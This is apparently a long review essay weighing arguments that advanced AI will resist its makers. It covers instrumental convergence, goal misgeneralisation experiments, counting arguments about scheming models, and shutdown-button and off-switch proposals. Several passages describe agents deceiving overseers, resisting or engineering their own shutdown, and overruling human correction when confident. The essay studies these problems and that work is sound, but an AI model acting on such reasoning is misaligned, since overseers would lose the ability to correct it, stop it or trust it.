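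Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must preserve its goals. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it need not, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue anything it wants. One objection, quoted on the paper's LessWrong page, is that developers will probably build systems that judge the whole future by their present values, because people are roughly like that. The objection seems right about such systems, but they would preserve their goals because of their particular design, not because intelligence requires it.

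Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also warns that a bias can make an outcome more likely while leaving it unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion favour round ones, but hardly anyone will say 500,000,000.

### How much power?

A system that pursues power could still stop well short of taking over the world, as nearly everyone who wants money stops short of robbing a bank. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the argument for extinction risk depends on what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks nobody has shown this. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a nation-state can seek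 power without obliterating every competitor, since it may give some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

Imperfect training does not by itself explain why a system would act against its makers. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. According to Thorstad, a dangerous system would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm. He put a version of this question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

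That exchange is good evidence that language models understand what people would object to, but it helps little in predicting what a superintelligence would do. This is because people who fear misaligned systems expect them to understand human morality perfectly well and lack the motivation to follow it.

Thorstad's criticisms of the theorem are stronger. He had published an earlier set in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He first argues that resistance to shutdown explains why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try to do so.

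He then proposes replacing the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If ten Dreamland states replace A in the example with outcomes A to D, going to Dreamland is best in ten cases out of thirteen. If this correctly predicts what agents do, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If it is wrong because a clever agent would regard all ten states as much the same, then counting states was never a reliable way to predict what agents do, and the original argument that agents would resist shutdown fails too.

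Thorstad also asks why it matters what an agent would do if its rewards were shuffled. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Listing more crimes he could commit against her would increase the number of shuffled preferences that favour crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor an AI system's training selects values by shuffling them.

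These arguments make I. J. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile seem easier to meet, because they remove the mathematical reason to think docility is rare. They do not refute the simpler idea behind the theorem, that an agent with an open-ended goal about the outside world can usually do more for that goal while it is running, however one counts the states. This gives the agent a reason to stay on, but its other values may outweigh that reason.

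### Do useful systems have to pursue goals?

All these arguments assume an agent that ranks outcomes on a single scale and acts on the ranking. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that useful systems must work this way. She lists three reasons people give for expecting goal-directed systems: goal-directed behaviour is valuable, training may produce it by accident, and systems that are somewhat goal-directed may come under pressure to become more consistent.

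The argument that AI systems will be pushed towards consistent preferences goes back to Omohundro. In a talk posted online as *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a chess program that should also play draughts. It needs a way to weigh one game against the other, such as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. An agent with inconsistent preferences can also lose money in trades. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with what it had at the start. If it could rewrite itself, it would have a reason to remove such loops.

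Grace replies that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. She calls such systems pseudo-agents. They could be useful, and they would rarely do anything shocking to achieve a goal. Perfect utility maximisation requires more computation than any physical machine can perform, so she concludes that every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent. That conclusion alone is not very reassuring, because no chess program calculates perfectly either, and the best ones still beat every human player. The danger depends on how far a system falls short of perfect maximisation, and whether it does so in the situations where consistency would be dangerous.

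*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* accepts that pseudo-agents are possible but expects them only among the first general AI systems, and expects the superintelligences that follow to be more consistent. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers her objections or that slightly rewording the argument avoids them.

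The best reply to Grace is that companies want AI to finish long tasks, which takes persistence. Suppose a job has a hundred steps, each with an obstacle. A system that gives up at 5 per cent of obstacles will finish the job about 0.6 per cent of the time, since 0.95 to the power of 100 is 0.006. One that gives up at 0.1 per cent will finish about 90 per cent of the time. Training that rewards finished jobs will strongly favour the persistent system, and more so as the jobs get longer. Commercial pressure therefore pushes Grace's pseudo-agents to become more like real agents, at least within a task.

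But a system that persists at a task does not necessarily develop a goal that lasts beyond it. Training can also reward a system for stopping when someone tells it to. The danger increases if training rewards a system for getting around restrictions, because the system may then treat a human instruction as one more obstacle, though experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Wrong goals or a mess?

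Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined one part of that question. They asked whether capable models, when they fail, behave as though they were consistently pursuing the wrong thing or behave erratically. They gave models the same problem many times, usually at least thirty, and split the error into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average:

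error = bias² + variance

Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. Suppose a model's code passes a software test in seven attempts out of ten. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.7 and the target is 1, so the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21. These add up to a total error of 0.30, which makes the error-incoherence 70 per cent. A model that failed every time would have an error-incoherence of zero, because all of its error would be bias.

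The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese model family. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also found that longer attempts at the same problem were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about its own disconnection.

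Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

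This finding counts against the view that greater capability automatically brings greater coherence, but it does not refute the third premise. Incoherence here means the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer errors of both kinds. Bias is also a poor stand-in for a wrong goal, because a model that always gets a chemistry question wrong may not know any chemistry. Most importantly, the study measures consistency between separate attempts, so if a system pursued a harmful plan coherently in one attempt out of a hundred and behaved well in the rest, the measure would record mostly variance. However, a takeover that needed thousands of copies to cooperate for months would be much harder if the copies kept pursuing different goals.

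Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, which also weakens the forecast. An agent in the world often cannot undo an action and average again, but it can check a plan several times before acting. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help too. They also chose tasks on which the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that where the two differ, error in the objective would come to dominate as models improve, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The models date from 2025, and the study does not explain why longer reasoning produces more scatter.

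### A tendency with conditions

Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The premise is defensible in roughly that form, but no one has established a law that intelligent systems resist their makers. A system will tend to resist if it consistently pursues an open-ended goal over a long period, if resistance has a good chance of working, and if nothing else it values outweighs the gain. Designers could try to prevent any of these conditions, for instance by limiting the system to short tasks or, as formal work on shutdown aims to do, by making it indifferent to the off switch.

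Some of the conditions for a system to resist its makers are becoming easier to meet. Companies are training agents for longer and longer tasks, and a more capable system is more likely to succeed if it resists. The remaining condition is about what else the system values, which greater capability does not determine. A weaker case for doom requires only that some systems meet all the conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares's case requires that nearly every superintelligence built with current methods meet them, even if its makers tried hard to make it care about human life. Instrumental convergence cannot show that such efforts fail, because it describes what follows from having a goal, not which goals training produces.

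## Why might safe goals be harder to build in than ability?

The second premise is that systems built with methods like today's will probably not have the goals their makers intended. These methods clearly do make systems capable, so anyone defending the premise has to explain why training would produce ability but not the intended goals. Yudkowsky argues in an essay on MIRI's website that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". A trait generalises when it carries over from training to new conditions, and researchers call the difference between the two sets of conditions a distribution shift. Yudkowsky expects good goals to be lost in a large shift that leaves ability intact. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also bases his estimate of the risk partly on the premise that aligned systems are harder to build than misaligned ones.

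The shift matters because developers cannot let a superintelligence try to kill its operators, mark the attempt as wrong and adjust the weights. They have to train the system while it is too weak or too confined to do much harm, and hope that the goals it acquires will still hold once it is stronger or less confined.

### What feedback can correct

One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that feedback corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. A system with a false belief about chemistry will make wrong predictions on many different tasks, and training will correct them. But a wrong goal may cause no errors in training. If a system with the goal of pleasing its graders and a system with the goal of helping people give the same answers to every training question, they earn the same scores, and training does not favor either.

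During training, a false belief or a wrong goal lowers the system's score if it affects the answers and goes uncorrected if it doesn't. The difference between them is much clearer after training. A capable agent with a false belief will keep meeting evidence against it and has a reason to correct it, because true beliefs help with almost any goal. It has no similar reason to correct a wrong goal, because it would be using that same goal to judge whether anything was wrong.

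An agent with a wrong goal does sometimes get worse results, but these can come too late to correct it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned a point for every tree it cut down on a small grid. New trees grew faster when more were standing, so the best policy was to leave some alone. At first the agent was so clumsy that cutting faster always earned it more points. Once it became good at cutting, it cut down all the trees in most copies of its world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. It recovered only because trees could still reappear on empty ground at a very low rate. When Shah and colleagues set that rate to zero, the agent cut down the last trees and never recovered.

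### The coin at the end of the level

A wrong goal can survive training even when every score is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained an agent to start at the left of a level and get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

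Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because anything heading right will run into many coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues also replicated the result, and found that their agent earned nearly as much when they made the coin invisible.

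The agent may have had another unintended goal besides "go right". When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The network's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So one part of the network had learned to go right and another to value the wall, even though the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and had made no mistake in the scoring.

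Small changes to the training levels helped agents learn to pursue the coin, but other tasks needed larger changes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues got an agent that could find coins anywhere by scattering them over only the rightmost fifth of the training levels. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

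Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training may fail to instil the right goal when few training levels distinguish it from a wrong one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the levels distinguishes the two goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most α on average, because it does perfectly well on all the other levels. Real training never reaches the best possible score exactly, so the wrong goal can survive if training stops within ε of the best score and α is no larger than ε. In two of their three maze tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the goals. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

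One proposed training method uses a second program to find levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable score, and the agent then practises on those. An agent with the wrong goal does worst on the levels that expose it, so those levels come up often in training even if they were originally rare. In theory, this guarantees nearly the best possible performance in any mixture of the available levels. In practice, the strongest version, which was given the exact best score for each level, worked even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. Weaker versions failed when such levels were too rare, and in one task a version that had to estimate the best score did worse than ordinary training.

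This is a promising result for mazes, but the guarantee has two conditions that matter for superintelligence. Developers must be able to train the system in situations where the goals would lead to different behaviour, and they must score its behaviour correctly in those situations. They can't meet the first condition with a real opportunity to overpower humanity, but they might meet it with a convincing simulation of one, if the system did not notice the difference.

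### Counting goals

Many goals fit the same training record. Some researchers argue that few of those goals are safe, so training will probably produce an unsafe one. Critics call this the counting argument.

The best-known attack on the counting argument is Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They criticise Carlsmith's argument about "schemers", AI systems that pretend to share their makers' aims while planning to act on their own. Carlsmith reasoned that a schemer could have almost any goal and still score well in training, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific one. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one.

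Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers, which saw only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. With 19,999 possible sums, the number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of them give nonsense for the remaining pairs. A function picked at random from these would get a new sum right about once in 19,999 tries, yet real networks learn to add. They do so even though bad solutions are within reach. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers steered networks to solutions that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These lay close to the solution that ordinary training found, which was right on 98.5 per cent of new cases.

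The underlying mistake, they argue, is to treat every possibility as equally likely when one knows nothing about the process that selects among them. The post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no single meaning until someone specifies the method. Similarly, the fraction of goals that are safe for people depends on how one lists the goals.

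In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, several defenders of the counting argument agree that training favours simple functions, because far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. That explains why networks learn to add. But they expect that even if simpler goals are counted as more likely, most of the probability would still fall on goals that are bad for people. They add that a capable scheming model would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so we couldn't infer its goal from those answers.

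One sceptical commenter replies by citing the coin experiment. A vast number of strange rules would have fitted the training levels in which the coin had been moved, yet the agents learned the intended one. Defenders respond that the coin agent was far too simple to scheme. This is true, but it also means the experiment cannot support the claim that scheming is likely.

I think the coin experiment supports both sides up to a point.

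As Belrose and Pope would expect, training produced a simple, natural rule rather than one of the countless bizarre ones that would also have fitted the original levels. But the rule was still the wrong one. We therefore learn very little from counting the possible goals, and need to ask which ones a given training method favours. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* includes an exchange that makes the same point about biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal cleverer than a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs again and again. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces "don't kill people" as reliably.

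In February 2024, Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That was before experiments in which language models behaved deceptively to avoid retraining. The estimate also covers less than their title suggests, because a system can have a wrong goal without hiding it, as the coin agent did.

They also doubt that AI systems have goals in the sense that the counting argument requires. In their view, a goal is only a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour, so the network has no separate "slot" that training could fill with the wrong goal. They may be right, but an agent that goes through the wall 114 times out of 114 is consistent enough to cause trouble, whether or not it has a goal in that sense.

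### A simple core for ability, but not for values

If training favours what is simple, it matters whether good goals are simple. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core. The same methods of forming beliefs and choosing actions work in many environments, which is why brains that evolved on the savannah could get people to the Moon. Training that rewards success on enough different tasks will tend to find those methods. He sees no comparable core for alignment.

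The finding that one factor explains most of the variation in models' test scores fits the first half of this argument, though abilities could also rise together because companies train larger models on more of everything. The second half relies on an older idea, the complexity of value. People care about health, freedom, friendship, fairness, novelty and much else, and no short formula seems to capture how they trade these off. Yudkowsky has also argued that value is fragile, so that leaving out a single component could ruin the result. In his best-known example, a machine that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever.

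One objection is that a safe system does not need all of human values, only a much shorter rule such as "do what your operators ask" or "leave people alone". Something like the first rule already generalises well. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that assistants trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. But short rules can hide a lot of detail. A machine that left people alone in every respect could not do anything useful, so its makers would have to specify which effects on people are acceptable. Doing that in general requires much of the detail that the rule seemed to avoid.

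### Understanding a value and having it

A machine that has read most of what people have written might already contain this detail. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had largely solved the problem of producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as a person does, which MIRI once treated as very hard. When asked whether it is acceptable to cure someone's headache by killing them, such a model gives a sensible answer. Barnett concluded that people who had expected this step to be difficult should now be more optimistic.

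Yudkowsky and others associated with MIRI answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. The reply to Thorstad's test of GPT-4o was similar.

Part of the dispute is about what MIRI's researchers predicted years ago, but the implications for today matter more. Barnett is right that developers no longer have to write out human values by hand. If a network already represents those values for the purpose of predicting text, training may need only to connect that representation to the network's choices. That could be much easier than creating the representation from nothing, but it would not happen automatically. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum, along with an instruction to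 answer once it knew every value. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" The model could do the arithmetic and had the instruction in its prompt, but it followed the pattern in the examples. Later models are far better at this, but the example shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still not use it.

Developers could also use the model's understanding more directly, by having one model grade another. But a powerful search for high grades will also find the grader's mistakes. Belrose and Pope describe an imaginary hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They offer this as evidence that such a system would not scheme. That is a fair point, since the plan involves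 no hacking or blackmail, but patients would still go without surgery.

### Errors that raters share

The scores in the coin experiment were always correct, but human grades contain errors, and Yudkowsky argues that these are especially harmful because they are regular. If each rater preferred the worse of two answers 20 per cent of the time at random, collecting more ratings would solve the problem, because the majority of a hundred raters would almost always be right. More ratings don't help when nearly all raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, because they only train the system more thoroughly to match that preference.

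Consistent mistakes by raters can make the wrong goal fit the training record better than the right one. If raters make the same kind of mistake in 2 per cent of 10,000 comparisons, the choices of a network that has learned what is really better will differ from theirs 200 times, while those of a network that has learned what raters approve of will always match. Training therefore favours the second network. The two would behave almost identically in ordinary use, but they would differ wherever it is easier to fool people than to satisfy them. In Yudkowsky's extreme version, a powerful system that seeks approval could deceive its operators, or replace them with something that always approves.

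The argument is strong against training that relies only on unaided human judgement. Developers can reduce raters' errors by giving them more time, tools or expert help, and on some tasks they can replace ratings with checks that are hard to fool, such as a formal proof. They can also look for patterns in the raters' mistakes, since a researcher might be able to describe and correct an error that a network can learn. These methods help little with plans whose consequences no person can follow, which are the plans people would most want a superintelligence for.

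### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky argues that human evolution is the only known case of a simple optimisation process producing general intelligence, and that it did not give people the goal it optimised for. Natural selection favoured the genes that left the most copies. It produced people who want food, sex, love and status, which led to children in ancestral conditions. People then invented contraception, which lets them have sex without reproducing. Their abilities still worked in the modern world, but their behaviour no longer closely followed what would spread their genes.

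Langosco and colleagues suggest why such substitutes arise. Hunger gives an animal frequent guidance, but the number of its descendants is known only after it dies. They cite earlier work which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better by the true measure when they learn from a substitute for it. So a process that selects for the true goal can favour agents that pursue a different one. Their own agents did something similar in a game where they had to collect keys to open chests. The agents had trained in mazes with few keys and many chests. When keys were plentiful, they still collected them all before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

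*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI training. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI system's ability that its alignment does not survive. Pope argues that most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits in the next generation. On this account, human ability rose sharply when people began to pass on much more of their knowledge through culture. At every step of training, gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, acts directly on everything the network has learned, so there is no comparable loss of learning that could end and cause a similar jump.

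The reply *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of this account misleading about evolutionary history. Mowshowitz objects that even if we could fully explain one development in human history, that would not justify refusing to use evolution as evidence for anything else, and that nobody applies such a strict rule to other comparisons. Pope answers that surface similarity is worthless when the causes differ. He imagines a car company, EVO-Inc, that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its safety record would be useless for judging other manufacturers' cars.

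Pope's argument weakens the prediction of a sudden jump more than it weakens the point about contraception. That point requires only that selecting for a result does not automatically create a desire for it, which the coin experiment also shows for gradient descent. But the analogy with evolution is weak evidence about how often this will happen or how bad it will be. Evolution could not have given early humans a desire to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene, whereas a language model has concepts of honesty and human welfare. Its trainers can also intervene in ways that, as Kraus noted, had no equivalent in natural selection. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complains that they offer the analogy in place of evidence for their central thesis. The complaint is fair to the extent that one case cannot support near-certainty.

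### How near is near enough?

All these arguments suggest that a system's goals will differ somewhat from the intended ones. Whether the difference is fatal depends on its kind as well as its size. Suppose people value ten things, and we score the world by multiplying together the shares of resources that go to each and taking the tenth root. The best division gives each thing 10 per cent. A machine that undervalues one of them, giving it 1 per cent and the others 11 per cent each, still achieves about 87 per cent of the best score, but a machine that leaves one out scores zero, because one of the numbers being multiplied is zero.

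That calculation assumes that every item is indispensable. If we instead add up the square roots of the ten shares, so that more of one thing can make up for the loss of another, leaving one out lowers the total by only about 5 per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite mathematical work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in support of the worse case, in which pursuing an incomplete goal drives the true value arbitrarily low. The claim that human values are fragile therefore depends on whether more of one can make up for the loss of another, and it is more plausible for some values than for others. Losing music would make the world poorer, for example, but nearly everything people care about would be lost if there were no people.

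A small amount of concern for people might be enough to prevent human extinction. If a machine gets less and less benefit from each extra unit of resources it devotes to a purpose, even slight concern for people will lead it to give them a share. A standard assumption is that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the resources, in which case a purpose with a millionth of the total weight receives a millionth of the resources. For a civilisation that captured most of the Sun's output, that share would be far more than the Earth receives, which is less than a billionth of the output. If benefits do not diminish, however, the machine will put everything into whatever it values most, leaving nothing for people if its concern for them is slight.

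A safe goal must also be about people themselves. The coin agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, responded to the wall where coins used to be. A machine trained on human approval might similarly value signs of contentment that it could produce more easily without us. This is why Yudkowsky expects failure even though he sets such a low bar for success. He thinks a goal that is slightly wrong in training may turn out to be about something else entirely once the machine has better ways to pursue it. Skeptics can reply that he has shown how this could happen but not that it usually will. Developers would need far less accuracy if they could notice and correct such a mistake after the system was running.

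## Can a capable agent be made to accept correction?

Developers who cannot give a system the right goals on the first try might still be safe if it lets them correct their mistakes. In his essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky contrasts this plan with the more ambitious one of building a system that wants exactly what people want, so that nobody ever needs to stop it. He thinks correction is the less hopeless plan, but he expects it to fail too.

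The technical term for accepting correction is corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems. The difficulty begins once an agent is capable enough to influence whether anyone uses its off switch, which weak programs cannot do.

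### Paying an agent to stop

An agent with an ordinary goal, like the machine that calculates digits of π, has a reason to keep running. Soares and colleagues tried to remove that reason by changing what the agent values. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent scores points for its normal work if they don't press the button, and for shutting down if they do.

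Whether an agent interferes with its shutdown button depends on how many points shutting down is worth. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the programmers have an even chance of pressing the button, and the agent can spend 1 point to make sure they don't. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and preventing the press is worth 9, so the agent prevents it. If shutting down is worth 16, leaving the button alone is worth 13 on average, but getting somebody to press it is worth 16. An agent that could not reach the button might do something alarming so that its programmers would press it. The agent has no reason to interfere in either direction only if shutting down is worth 10, the same as normal work.

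Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building an agent whose final goal is its own shutdown and which does useful work as a means to that end. If it escaped human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. They accept that such an agent would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this problem is not so serious.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no preference either way. A fixed payment of 10 would not achieve this for long, because an agent whose prospects improved would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. They therefore examined a payment that adjusts itself, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. Let *N* be the agent's score for normal work and *S* its score for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives *S* plus a compensation *f*:

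*f* = E[*N* | not pressed] − E[*S* | pressed]

Here E is the average the agent expects, given the action it has just taken. The first term gives the agent the total it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second cancels the total it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any of that total to prevent or cause a press. It also shuts down when the button is pressed, because nothing it does afterwards can change *f*.

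Unfortunately, before the press this agent behaves exactly like one that believes nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and it would take a minute to make the machines obey the button too. If the machines failed to stop after a press, *S* would fall, but the compensation would rise by the same amount. The agent therefore gains nothing by doing this work and won't do it, even if the machines could do great damage. For the same reason, it has no incentive to keep the button working when it rewrites its own code or builds a successor.

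The compensation can also encourage the agent to cause its own shutdown. Suppose its goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal work, given no press, would be 10. The agent would get 10 for heads and 10 in compensation for tails. Outside this simple example, such an agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

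Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the expectation might solve the coin problem, but they found the machinery problem harder. They had no proposal that met all their requirements. They also rejected the simpler idea of penalising deception, because the agent would then have a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty did not cover. They compared such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

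Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper, later called corrigibility "anti-natural" to the kind of reasoning that makes a system capable. He compares it to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The exception might hold in training, but he expects it to break on new problems. The comparison treats accepting shutdown as a mistake in reasoning, like a wrong sum, but it is a mistake only if shutdown would frustrate the agent's goal, and an agent could have other goals. The paper also did not prove that corrigibility is impossible. The explainer *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that the paper's results follow directly from expected utility maximisation, the rule of choosing whatever has the highest average score. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon that rule.

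### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps the rule but changes what the agent knows. Its robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot treats her decision as evidence about whether the plan was good.

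Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person never errs, waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep her off switch working, without any extra reward for doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person the robot never loses by waiting, and gains if its estimate allows that the plan could either help or harm her.

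But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. This is more than the 2 from acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.01. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

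This makes it harder to oversee systems that know more than their overseers. As such a system learns, it becomes more confident, while the people checking its work go on making mistakes at roughly the same rate. A robot that is 90 per cent sure of itself will defer to an overseer who is right 95 per cent of the time, but one that is 99 per cent sure will not. Sometimes we would want the robot to overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the calculation uses the robot's own confidence, so a robot that is wrongly 99 per cent sure overrules people just as readily as one whose confidence is justified.

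Higher stakes can make the robot more willing to defer. If the one-in-a-hundred failure has a value of −500 instead of −10, acting is worth 4.9 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 14.9*e*, so the robot defers as long as the person errs less than about a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would further favour deferring. A system that took the possibility of disaster seriously might therefore go on accepting correction from people much less able than itself, provided it recognised the disaster as one.

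Even a faultless person may decide badly if she lacks information. Suppose the robot has checked a bridge and knows it is safe, but the person knows only that bridges of this type often collapse. Given what she knows, she would be right to stop the robot. The robot would expect this, so it would be right to cross without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases like this, where the person and the robot each know things the other doesn't. Talking more would help them with the bridge, but it would help less with a plan that no person could follow.

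Makers cannot solve the problem by adding more doubt, because an agent that doubts itself too much becomes ineffective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of effectiveness grows as the agent has more actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from her decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the off switch, use those sources to learn what she wants, and then decide for itself.

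Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an agent whose makers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and to find out what produces it. The agent is uncertain and learns from people, but it is trying to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist people who tried to stop it drugging them. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot is uncertain about the right thing, namely what is good for the person. Whether training can produce such an agent is a milder form of the earlier question about safe goals, since the agent needs only to care about getting the answer right.

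### What Thornley proved

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) examines which patterns of preference cause trouble, regardless of what the agent values. He asks for less than full corrigibility. The agent should shut down when somebody presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why this is hard, and they cover more kinds of agent than the earlier results.

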